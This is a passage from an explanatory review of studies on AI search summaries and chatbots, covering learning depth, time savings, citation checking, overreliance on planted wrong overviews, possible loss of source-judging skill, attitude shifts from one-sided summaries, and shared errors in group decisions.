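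### Why the results differ

| Study | With AI | Without AI | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | ChatGPT, an AI Overview or a prepared summary | Google search or a list of links | Felt learning and the richness of written advice | Lower with AI |
| Luettgau and colleagues | A chatbot without web access | Internet search | Belief in true and false political claims | No clear difference |
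| Taylor and Richey | ChatGPT | Google search | Learning, confidence and comprehension | Similar learning and confidence, better comprehension with AI |
| *Generating the Past* | One AI-written text | One human-written text of similar length | Recall of facts | Higher with AI |

The table suggests that AI does best when people are tested on facts and worst when they have to write something of their own. This makes sense because a summary gives readers the main facts, which are most of what they need for a multiple-choice question. Written advice also depends on details, examples and reasons, which a summary tends to drop first.

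The subjects differ in the same way, with some studies covering things people do, such as planting a garden or living more healthily, and others covering facts, such as a crime rate or the date of a strike. The press summary of Melumad and Yun's work that infoDOCKET published makes the same distinction, describing AI as potentially less useful than web search for learning how to do things. But the subject and the type of test always changed together in these experiments, so either could explain the different results. None tested people who had researched gardening on their recall of planting dates, or asked people who had researched immigration to write advice to a friend.

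The results also depend on what AI is compared with. Web search gives people several sources and makes them choose. People using AI did better than people using web search only in Taylor and Richey's experiments, and only on comprehension. On other measures and in other experiments, they did the same or worse. They did do better than people given a single text, who had no sources to choose between. This fits the theory that finding and combining sources builds depth, but the single-text experiments didn't measure depth, so they can't confirm it.

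For the parent whose child has a bumped head, recall and belief probably matter most at first, because she needs to know which signs mean the child should see a doctor. She is unlikely to lose much by reading an accurate, complete summary instead of the pages. Depth would matter more if the child had repeated concussions and she had to make decisions about sport and school over several months.

### Knowledge per session and knowledge per minute

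People who use AI summaries usually finish sooner, so an experiment can find that they learned less in a session even if they learned more per minute. Suppose one gardener spends 12 minutes reading web pages and learns nine useful facts, while another spends four minutes with a summary and learns six.

The first gardener learned more per session, nine facts to the second gardener's six, but the second learned twice as many per minute, 1.5 against 0.75. Whether the second gardener ends up learning more depends on how she uses the eight minutes she saved. If she reads two more equally useful summaries, she will have 18 facts. If half of each new summary repeats what she already knows, she will have 12, which is still more than nine. If she spends the time gardening instead, she will still have six facts, and she may prefer that.

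Melumad and Yun found that people who read summaries spent less time and learned less deeply per session, but without the size of either difference, we can't work out who learned more per minute. Reading several summaries also adds facts more easily than depth. Three summaries might give the second gardener 18 separate tips without helping her understand why half of them won't work in her soil.

In the British trial, people with chatbots spent an average of 17.9 minutes on their two topics, and people with search engines spent 19.8. If both groups really learned the same amount, the chatbot users learned roughly 10% more per minute. But the uncertainty about how much they learned is much larger than 10%, so this advantage may not be real.

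*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found more clearly that AI search saves time. People using it reached decisions faster than those using ordinary search, and about as accurately when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to rely on it anyway, so measuring speed alone would overstate the benefit of AI search by counting false answers as knowledge.

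### Paid volunteers and immediate tests

Most of these participants took part for pay, and in Melumad and Yun's experiments the pay did not depend on the quality of the advice. That gave participants a good reason to finish quickly, and a summary makes this easy. People who care about the answer might read further. Hedrih notes that the result held in later experiments on subjects that mattered personally to the participants. This makes low motivation a less convincing explanation but does not rule it out, because a participant who cares about healthy eating still has less at stake than a patient choosing a treatment.

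The models are also out of date, since the history experiments and the British trial both used GPT-4o, which has had several generations of successors. Newer models make fewer mistakes and can fetch current pages, so repeating the studies would probably give AI better results for recall and belief. It might not improve depth, because if people build deep knowledge by working through sources, a better summary leaves them even less of that work to do.

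Most of the tests came soon after the reading, in the same session. The history participants answered questions right after each text, and the British participants rated the statements again after their research. Such tests are adequate for someone who needs a fact once, but a parent who reads about concussion today may not need the information again for a year. If Melumad and Yun are right about how people build knowledge, those who worked through the pages should remember more than those who read a summary, and the gap should widen over the following weeks. But both groups might forget nearly everything, or people might remember the clearer text longer. A second test a few weeks later, with the same questions and a new piece of advice to write, would help to decide between these possibilities.

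## Do readers check the sources, and do they notice when a summary is wrong?

Citations let readers check a summary for errors, but people seldom open the cited pages. When researchers planted wrong answers, many people accepted them, and in one experiment people checked wrong answers no more often than right ones.

### How often people open a cited page

The best record of everyday behaviour comes from 900 American adults who let the Pew Research Center track their web browsing in March 2025. About 58% of them ran at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Between them they visited Google results pages 91,121 times. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew reports that people clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without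 a summary. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% figure is probably a little low, because the researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited links, while the median overview in Xu and colleagues' later audit had eight citations. A phone may show no sources until the reader taps "Show more". Even if the true figure were three times as high, readers would click on a cited page in only 3 of every 100 visits.

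The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't show that overviews stop people from clicking, because Google chooses which searches get an overview, and those searches differ from the rest. Someone who types the name of a shop wants its website and will click through to it regardless of what else is on the page, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not need a website. Pew's researchers allowed for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits, and the gap remained. For a short search that wasn't phrased as a question, the odds of a click were about half as high when an overview appeared. But wording is only a rough guide to what a person wants, and the researchers say their data can't establish cause. They also collected the results pages in April, some weeks after the searches, so they will have misjudged whether some pages had shown an overview.

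People also leave most sources unchecked when they use chatbots. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. Even with that instruction, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references on every system. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated as poor. Ouyang and Narechania call the study preliminary, and twelve students are far too few to rank the chatbots, but the low rates are consistent with Pew's much larger dataset.

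Not opening these links probably did no harm in most cases, but click records can't show whether people check the sources when an answer is wrong, because nobody recorded which answers were wrong.

### What happens when the overview is wrong

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, deliberately made the overview wrong. They gave each of 261 people one medical question: whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps with low back pain. They took the correct answers from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. According to those reviews, only melatonin helps.

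Participants could type any search and open any result. One group saw ten ordinary links. A second group saw the same kind of page with an AI overview at the top, and the researchers had instructed the model to give the wrong answer when someone searched for the answer directly. A third group saw the same kind of overview and also had a chatbot that coached them in judging sources.

| | Ten links | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and coach |
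|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

Correct answers fell from 65.9% among people with ten links to 43.2% among people with the wrong overview. After the researchers allowed for the question and for how familiar people were with the topic, the odds ratio was 0.26. This means the wrong overview cut the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, by about three-quarters. The drop in odds sounds larger than the drop in percentages, but both describe the same result.

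The two groups were about equally confident. This is arguably the more worrying finding, because people who doubt an answer may ask a doctor or look again later, and the people the overview misled had no more reason to do so than anyone else.

The overview seems to have misled people mainly when its wrong answer was hopeful. When it wrongly rejected melatonin, most people apparently found it easy to ignore. Across all three groups, 89.4% answered that question correctly, so only about nine people got it wrong. About 46 people in the overview group gave a wrong answer, so at least 37 of them must have had one of the other two questions. On those questions the overview wrongly endorsed a treatment, as did many of the ordinary results. Snippets that said only "yes" were about twice as common as snippets that said only "no".

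This experiment measures overreliance, meaning readers' reliance on a summary that is wrong. It doesn't measure the average harm of real summaries, because no group saw a correct overview, which would presumably have helped. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct overview would have raised the share of right answers from 65.9% to 75%. That is a gain of about 9 percentage points, compared with a loss of about 23 from a wrong overview, so overviews would do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 29% of them were wrong. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but some medical mistakes are more serious than others.

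Real errors also tend to be less blatant than a reversed conclusion. Many are omissions, as in the health audit, and readers may find those harder to notice than a false statement.

### Who checks, and when

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether people can tell which chatbot answers are doubtful and save their checking for those. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers, chosen at random, were right and three were wrong. For example, the chatbot named either Colombia, which is right, or Venezuela as the South American country with the highest plant diversity after Brazil. Participants earned ten pence for each correct answer and could click a button below the chatbot's answer to open a Google search. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

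Most participants behaved the same way on every question. Eighty-two visited a website other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked, but only the remaining 54 people checked on some questions and not others, which limited how large a difference there could be.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other websites. They were also more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But the researchers asked about trust at the end, so some people may have reported less trust because they had just noticed the chatbot make a mistake. The chatbot's tone also mattered a little. People who got a version that used emojis and friendly phrases were more likely to agree with its wrong answers, though not clearly more likely to agree overall.

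Checking on the web didn't reliably help. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, while those who consulted another AI tool were somewhat more accurate overall. This is probably largely because the researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict. For the chatbot's wrong answer, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results, so anyone who checked quickly could easily find a page that confirmed the mistake. A web search should help more with ordinary factual questions.

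The browser records also show that counts of clicks on citations miss most of the checking. Links in the chatbot's answers made up only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited, because those who checked ran their own searches. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, most often by looking for more information online, but only 14 people said they always did. Pew's 1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people check an overview, since some will have run another search instead of clicking a citation. The 82 diligent participants are also a poor guide to daily life, because their study paid for right answers and put a search button under the chatbot's reply.

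### How a citation can raise trust without being opened

A citation can lead readers to trust an AI answer even if they never click the link. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews by Northwestern University researcher Nick Hagar and colleagues with 20 people who use AI to follow the news. Participants scanned the citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without opening the links. Some called trust a "transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited it.

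Trusting a summary because it cites a reputable source makes sense only if the summary is faithful to that source. CNN's reputation depends on its editors, who have no part in writing the summary. A parent could trust an overview's advice to keep a child awake because it cites a hospital, even though the hospital never gave that advice. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the interviewees knew that AI answers were imperfect and still turned to established news outlets for important stories.

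Twenty interviews can't measure how much this reasoning matters. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) measured how references affect trust in an experiment with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers collected from Google's AI search on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. One group saw the answers without references, and another saw them with clickable links. Everyone rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

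References raised the score by 0.091 points, a small effect and much weaker than the CNN remark might suggest. Bad references seem to have worked about as well as good ones. For seven of the questions, the researchers randomly swapped one link for a broken or irrelevant one, and average trust fell by only 0.021 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also found no sign that people who met a bad link on their first question became more suspicious.

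The test was hard for readers because the other links in each answer still worked, so they had to click on the one bad link to notice the problem. Participants who had references spent about six seconds longer on each question, enough time to glance at a list of sources but hardly enough to read one. Li and Aral measured trust rather than belief, so their results don't show how many people came to believe something false.

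### Where students look

An eye tracker can show whether people look at information about sources even when they don't click on it. For *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, researchers recorded the eye movements of 96 students as they worked on a problem about the rules for returning goods bought online. A third used only ChatGPT, a third used only Bing without AI answers, and a third could switch between the two. The researchers told all of them to check the relevant claims.

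| | ChatGPT only | Web search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Tried to confirm a claim with a second source | 25.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| Trust in the tool, out of 5 | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Minutes spent on both tasks | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Score on the second task | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

The students who had only ChatGPT trusted their tool most and looked at sources least, partly because the experiment didn't let them open outside pages. They could look only at the source details ChatGPT displayed, and could consult "a second source" only by asking ChatGPT for one. The figures therefore don't show how much students with ChatGPT would check if they were free to. Pew's panellists could open any page, so their behaviour is better evidence of that.

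The second task tested transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to a new problem. Students had ten minutes to solve a different case from the same field. Those with both tools did best, and those with ChatGPT alone did worst. However, each student kept the same tools for this task, so the scores measure how well students worked with those tools, not what they had learned to do without them. Graders also gave marks for the quality of the sources, which put students who could not open web pages at a disadvantage.

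Comparing the two groups with web access is more useful. Adding ChatGPT to ordinary search raised the second-task score by about five points and saved more than two minutes, and the students didn't look at sources any less. So an AI answer doesn't necessarily reduce checking when people have been told to check and also have a search engine. Every group was told to check, so it is impossible to tell how much of this was due to the instruction.

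### Can a better interface help?

Designers have built tools to prompt readers to check the sources. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few user studies have compared these tools, and the results so far are modest.

The Socratic coach in Bink and colleagues' experiment asked users how they would judge a source and suggested techniques such as looking up who runs a website, but it would not answer the medical question. Nearly everyone in that group tried the coach. Some liked being made to think, but others wanted an answer, and one complained, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

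The helper did not clearly improve answers. People who had it were right 52.2% of the time, against 65.9% for those with ten links. The difference (odds ratio 0.49) was not significant at the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses. Bink and colleagues describe the helper group as matching the ten-link group, but a non-significant result doesn't show that groups almost 14 percentage points apart performed equally well. They also didn't directly test the difference between the wrong overview with and without the helper, which is the most important comparison for a remedy. People with the helper did 9 points better, but with groups of this size, a rough calculation puts the true effect anywhere from 6 points worse to 24 points better.

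People may have spent time talking to the helper that they would otherwise have spent on the sources. The conversations lasted about three minutes on average, and the researchers had expected the whole study to take seven. Only 42.4% of the group then opened any search result. A helper that opened two conflicting pages side by side might do more good than one that explains why people should compare pages.

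Another approach is to label answers by how reliable they are likely to be. Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta when they did the research, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about houseplant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong. One multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and another gave a starting dose five times too high. Depending on the group, the screenshot came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or nothing extra.

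People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and incorrect ones at 3.63. Confidence indicators shifted ratings by the same amount, with answers marked as high-confidence scoring 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. No type of indicator clearly differed from the others in its effect on perceived accuracy, and the indicators' small effects on trust disappeared once the researchers revealed which answers were correct.

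That disappearance is only weak evidence against the labels, because people who have seen the answer no longer need a hint. A bigger limitation is that the researchers attached high- and low-confidence labels to right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment shows that people respond slightly to a label, but not whether an accurate label would help them avoid mistakes. Participants also saw only a screenshot, so they had no sources to open.

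Confidence labels can also mislead because people interpret them differently. In interviews with eight users, some took "85%" to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought 85% of the answer was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer and she didn't need to, so a label intended to prompt checking would discourage her from doing it.

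Li and Aral found a similar problem with coloured highlighting. They marked statements in green if Google had found similar content elsewhere and in orange if it had found conflicting content or none. The colours lowered trust by 0.157 points, and orange on its own lowered it further. But people who saw the highlighting spent about five seconds less on each question than people who didn't. They became more doubtful without looking more closely, which helps only if they doubt the statements that are wrong.

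### Did people check before?

Defenders of AI summaries can reply, with some justification, that people rarely checked sources in ordinary search either. Pew's panellists clicked a result on only 15% of visits to pages without an overview. In Bink and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the people given ten ordinary links still got the answer wrong, and those who opened any results opened only about two. Their first clicks also looked more like a search for good news than an effort to check. Across the three groups, 56% of first clicks went to results whose snippets said only "yes" and fewer than 2% to results whose snippets said only "no", although the "no" results made up nearly a fifth of the total.

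Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research, covering five experiments, in which people who searched online to evaluate false news became more likely to believe it. Bink and colleagues point out that wrong answers in the older boxes at the top of Google's results misled people in much the same way as the AI overview in their study. Li and Aral found little sign that attributing an answer to a machine makes people more likely to trust it. Participants who saw the same text as an ordinary search result trusted it about as much or slightly more.

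However, people can open a page without meaning to check a claim and still find a reason to doubt it. With a list of links, they usually have to open a page to get a full answer, and they may notice that its author sells the treatment it recommends or that the article is ten years old. They also see several snippets, which sometimes disagree. With an overview, they have an answer before they open anything, so looking at a source becomes an extra task.

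Bink and colleagues' results can't show which account is right. Only the group with the overview saw a planted falsehood at the top of the page, so the gap between that group and the one with ten links combines the effect of the summary format with the effect of false information. A better experiment would put the same wrong answer in an overview for some people and in the first ordinary result for others, with correct versions of both for comparison. If both wrong versions misled people equally, the problem would be that people trust whatever comes first, and AI summaries would have changed little. If the overview misled more people, and fewer of them opened a second page, the summary itself would be making people check less.

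Researchers would also need to test this outside the laboratory. They could hide overviews from a random half of volunteers for several weeks, as Agarwal and Sen did, and identify the searches whose overviews auditors judged wrong. A few days later, they could ask both groups what they believed about those subjects. This would cover real errors at the rate they occur, among people who wanted to know the answer.

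## What happens to judgement over time, and when many people read the same answer?

Most experiments on AI answers last less than an hour, so they can't show whether years of reading summaries would make people worse at judging what they read. They also test people one at a time, but when a whole public reads the same summary, everyone can make the same mistake, even if each reader is better informed than before.

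### Four weeks of judging headlines

The best-known longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, MIT Media Lab, 2025), followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. It tested a chatbot that helps people judge news, not AI summaries of the web, so it is only indirect evidence about summaries.

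Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each one they judged four headlines alone, discussed the same four with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, and then gave a final verdict. After that they judged four new headlines without help. The chatbot could search Google and was instructed to argue people out of wrong answers. The researchers had already removed the headlines the chatbot got wrong.

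Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when people had the chatbot. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, the Media Lab's own article by Conner-Simons, describes this as 21 percent more accurate. That slightly understates the gain, because 21 points is more than 21% of any starting score below 100.

The change in people's accuracy without help depends on whether they were tested before or after using the chatbot that day. On new headlines judged just after using it, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The study's warning that AI may damage people's ability to spot fakes rests on this drop. On headlines judged beforehand, accuracy was only 6.8 points lower, with a plausible range from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

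The test people took before using the chatbot is the better guide to their lasting ability, because someone who has just debated four headlines with the chatbot may be tired or may be waiting for it to supply the answer. Rani and colleagues suggest both explanations, and think people partly recovered between sessions.

Even the smaller fall may have nothing to do with AI, because no group did the same task for four weeks without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) makes this objection. People may try less hard the third time. The drop after using the chatbot came almost entirely from fake news, while accuracy on real news held steady. That looks more like lowered suspicion than tiredness, though a tired person who answers "real" by default would produce the same pattern. The study is also small. It recruited 105 people and lost more than a third of them,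 and with four headlines at each stage, one extra mistake lowers a participant's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

After a month of sessions with a chatbot that explained its evidence, the 67 participants showed no detectable gain in their own ability, although 18 of them had become more convinced that the chatbot was teaching them.

### Ten days after reading a summary

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, came closer to testing summaries. They asked 961 American adults to judge claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. One group read an AI summary with a suggested verdict and its sources. Another worked through the evidence step by step with an AI guide, a third read unrelated news, and a fourth did their own searches. About ten days later, those who came back judged five new claims without the AI.

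| | AI summary | AI guide | Unrelated news | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first session | 84.0% | 83.5% | 59.1% | 73.2% |
| Correct on new claims ten days later | 60.8% | 58.7% | 61.4% | 77.1% |
| Came back for the second session | 70.6% | 74.5% | 67.3% | 45.8% |

The summary helped people a great deal while they had it, but they seem to have learned nothing from it that they could use later. It doesn't seem to have harmed them either, since they did about as well on new claims as people who had read unrelated news. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so the comparison is fair, but by a rough calculation the true difference could be up to about 8 points in either direction.

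The people who searched for themselves scored 16 points higher than the summary group. This is only weak evidence that summaries deprive readers of useful practice, because Churina and colleagues recruited the search group later than the others and fewer than half of its members returned. Those who did return scored about as well on new claims without help as they had on the first set with a search engine, which a few minutes of practice is unlikely to explain. They may have been better informed from the start, or some may have looked up the answers. The researchers report that the advantage remains after a pessimistic correction for dropouts, but no such correction can fully replace random assignment.

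Making people look at evidence before they see an AI's verdict may not solve the problem. In an experiment that Trattner describes, 474 people completed a practice session and then judged 16 new health claims about eight days later. In the practice session, one group saw an AI's verdict straight away, another looked at evidence and committed to an answer before seeing the verdict, and a third used sources instead of an AI. Looking at evidence first showed no advantage over seeing the verdict first, and the estimate slightly favoured the group that saw the verdict first.

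Studies lasting months have looked at other skills. Trattner cites data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, in which those who took up AI got higher homework marks but lower marks in closed-book exams. He also cites a study of doctors performing colonoscopies without AI, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Neither study assigned AI at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that people overlook the risk of losing skills to AI, cites a four-month study in which users of AI assistants did worse on several measures, but that study was small and concerned essay writing. Trattner also mentions a decision-making experiment in which people showed no loss of skill after using AI.

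### Does the skill of judging sources fade?

There is no long-term study of summaries, so the claim that relying on them will make people worse at judging sources rests on an argument. The argument is that judging sources is a skill, skills fade without practice, and summaries remove that practice.

There is good evidence that judging sources is a skill. Churina and colleagues cite research in which professional fact-checkers did far better than novices, largely because they leave an unfamiliar page to read about it on other sites. Teaching people this habit makes them more accurate, but they still fall for weak signs of credibility, which suggests that most people never become very good at judging sources. People with little of this skill have little of it to lose, and in the medical search experiment by Bink's team, many participants went wrong even with ordinary links.

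Skills fade without practice, though at very different rates. Trattner notes that among pilots who fly mostly on autopilot, mental skills such as navigation and remembering procedures suffer most. Judging a source is also a mental skill, so it may be vulnerable. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a mathematical model to data from four fields, including colonoscopy and exam performance, and estimates rates of forgetting that differ by a factor of about 25. Judging sources isn't one of the four, and people also practise it away from search engines, for instance when a relative forwards a rumour or a salesman makes a promise.

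People can also fail to build a skill in the first place. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants worked on 11 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then three more without it. Those who had used the AI solved 71% of the last three, and the others solved 77%. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% for those who had used the AI and 89% for the others.

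Ten or fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't make people forget arithmetic they learned at school. More likely, the AI users missed the warm-up that the others were getting, or became less willing to make an effort. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final fraction problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this gap may partly reflect existing differences between them. The tests also came immediately afterwards, so Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. If missed practice is the cause, the risk is probably greater for a teenager who grows up with summaries than for an adult who learned to search without them.

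There is some direct evidence that AI answers take away readers' practice at judging sources. In *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), participants kept a diary while they spent eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google with AI Overviews switched off. The Google group described choosing information by its credibility in 43 of 140 entries, compared with none of 98 for the ChatGPT group. The Google group also mentioned checking a claim against another source in 19% of entries, compared with 3% for the ChatGPT group.

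Only 21 of the 40 Google users and 14 of the 40 ChatGPT users finished, and their diaries include only what they thought worth writing down. Still, the gap between the two groups' diaries is wide enough to be hard to dismiss. Mittal and colleagues tested knowledge of nutrition rather than judgement, so the study doesn't show that anyone's judgement got worse. The Google group scored slightly higher overall on that test, but the difference could be due to chance.

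The argument is therefore plausible, but nobody has tested its conclusion. According to Trattner, a proper test would randomly assign people to practise with AI, practise without it or do something unrelated, and later have all of them judge new claims without AI. In his invented example, people who have just practised with AI score 20 percentage points higher with the tool than without it. That gap measures how useful the tool is, but doesn't show whether anyone has lost a skill. To detect a loss, researchers must compare people who used AI with people who didn't, and for summaries they would have to do so over months.

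In the same example, everyone later takes a test without AI. People who practised with AI score 70%, those who practised without it also score 70%, and those who did not practise score 60%. Practising with AI looks no better than ordinary practice but clearly better than none, so readers can't interpret a claim about AI's effect on skill without knowing what the comparison group did.

### When is it reasonable to rely on a helper?

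Even if people do get worse at judging sources, defenders of summaries can argue that this may not matter much, because people have always divided intellectual work. Hardly anyone checks an encyclopedia entry against the original research or repeats a doctor's blood test. Trattner accepts that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. On the defenders' view, relying on a helper is reasonable if the helper is reliable and someone can detect its failures.

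The history of calculators gives the reply some support. In the 1970s, some teachers feared that calculators would leave children unable to count. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on calculators and computers in mathematics teaching, and finds no general loss of skill. Pupils who practised with calculators and took tests without them gained little skill and lost none. But their teachers could decide when to put the calculators away, whereas an adult searching at home has no teacher to do this.

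Voinea and colleagues also think the comparison with calculators fails. A calculator does the sum, but its user still has to decide which numbers to add and what the total means. A language model can do all of this and return text that looks finished. A calculator also gives the right result if the user enters the right numbers, whereas a language model can give a wrong answer to a well-worded question, so the user has to check it.

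AI summaries only partly meet the two conditions. They seem reliable enough for many simple facts, but much less so for long medical questions. Readers are also poor at detecting failures, as Warren's team found in an experiment on confidence labels.

However, someone other than the reader can detect the failure. Everyone who looks up an encyclopedia entry sees the same text, so one expert can spot a mistake and get it corrected for all of them. But an expert may never see the summary a parent got when she asked about a bumped head. Outside audits can help to some extent, but they measure error rates more easily than they find the particular answer that misled someone.

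Losing the ability to judge sources is also more serious than forgetting long division, which does little harm because calculators so rarely fail. Readers need to judge sources to notice when a summary has failed, so losing that ability is harmful for as long as summaries contain mistakes that matter.

### One-sided summaries and 2,004 readers

A summary can influence people without stating anything false. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results on its topic, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from those results after being told to stress only the benefits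 or only the harms. A control group of 396 saw no summary.

The table gives the average shift towards the summary's position, compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

| | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Support for a related policy | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

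The effects were small. Each kind of summary moved attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Summaries stressing harms moved all three outcomes, while those stressing benefits clearly moved only attitudes. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the two, so the study does not establish that warnings persuade better.

Summaries stressing benefits had the most effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the topic and people who trusted AI in general. With summaries stressing harms, familiarity with the topic made no clear difference to attitudes, but intentions and policy views shifted further among people with more trust in AI. The researchers asked about familiarity and trust after people had seen the page, so the page may have affected some of their answers.

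The summaries contained only information already in the search results, so emphasis alone was enough to influence people. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle affected attitudes slightly more and had no clear further effect on the other measures. But the control group saw no prominent text, so a one-sided paragraph written by a person might have worked just as well. Participants also couldn't click on anything, and they answered questions straight afterwards. Xu, Dash and colleagues made their summaries one-sided on purpose, so their experiment can't show how often real overviews lean one way.

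A small shift in opinion can matter more across a population than in one person, because shifts in the same direction don't cancel out. Suppose a town is evenly split before a vote on water fluoridation, and its residents' views follow a bell curve. If a summary moved everyone by a quarter of a standard deviation, the split would become about 60 to 40. This assumes that every resident reads a summary with the same slant and that the effect lasts until the vote, neither of which the experiment tested.

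### Twenty-five readers and one mistake

Shared errors can hurt a group even when the summary is better than the pages it replaces. Suppose 25 people decide by majority vote whether a claim is true. Each reads a different source and has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. On average only seven or eight people will be wrong, and a wrong majority takes 13. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785.

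Now suppose that all 25 read and believe one summary, which is right 90% of the time. Each person's chance of being right rises from 70% to 90%. But they all vote the same way, so the majority is also right 90% of the time, and the risk of a wrong decision rises from about 2% to 10%.

This loss arises only when people decide together. If 25 parents each decide on their own whether to call a doctor, an average of 22.5 decide correctly with the summary and 17.5 with separate sources, so the summary is better. In a vote or a discussion, people who have read different sources can correct one another, but if everyone has read the same wrong summary, nobody has the right answer.

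The 98% figure depends heavily on the sources being independent, and web pages often copy one another. Twenty-five news sites may all carry one agency's report. If every source repeats a single original that is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right only 70% of the time, much less often than the summary. If the sources go back to five independent originals, with five readers for each, the majority is right about 84% of the time, still less often than the summary. It takes nine independent originals, with equal numbers of readers, to reach 90%. The summary therefore does harm only on questions where the public would otherwise have drawn on more than about nine independent originals.

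The same calculation shows how a summary could be more accurate than its sources. If it followed the majority of nine independent pages, each right 70% of the time, it would be right about 90% of the time. It would do the pooling for readers, but with nine pages instead of 25.

Real readers don't all believe what they read. In Bink's experiment, 43% of people answered correctly despite a wrong overview. If each of the 25 voters independently had the same chance of answering correctly, the majority would reject a wrong summary about a quarter of the time. This would raise the group's overall accuracy from 90% to about 92%.

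Using different AI systems could help more. When Churina and colleagues compared several tools, Perplexity judged a viral hoax to be true, while ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode correctly rejected it. Suppose 25 readers were split evenly among five systems, each right 90% of the time and making independent errors. The majority of readers would be right about 99% of the time, slightly more often than if each had read a separate page. The real figure would be lower because systems that retrieve the same pages will share some mistakes. People who all take their summaries from Google would get none of this benefit.

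## How much traffic do summaries take from websites?

A reader who stops at Google's summary might otherwise have visited a website, or might never have opened a page. To count lost visits, researchers have to estimate what people would have clicked on without the summary. One team found that AI Overviews cut clicks by about 40% on the searches where they appear. Another found that English Wikipedia lost only about 5% of its visits from search engines. These findings can both be right, because the first covers only searches that show an AI Overview and the second covers one website's overall search traffic.

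### What happened when Google News left Spain

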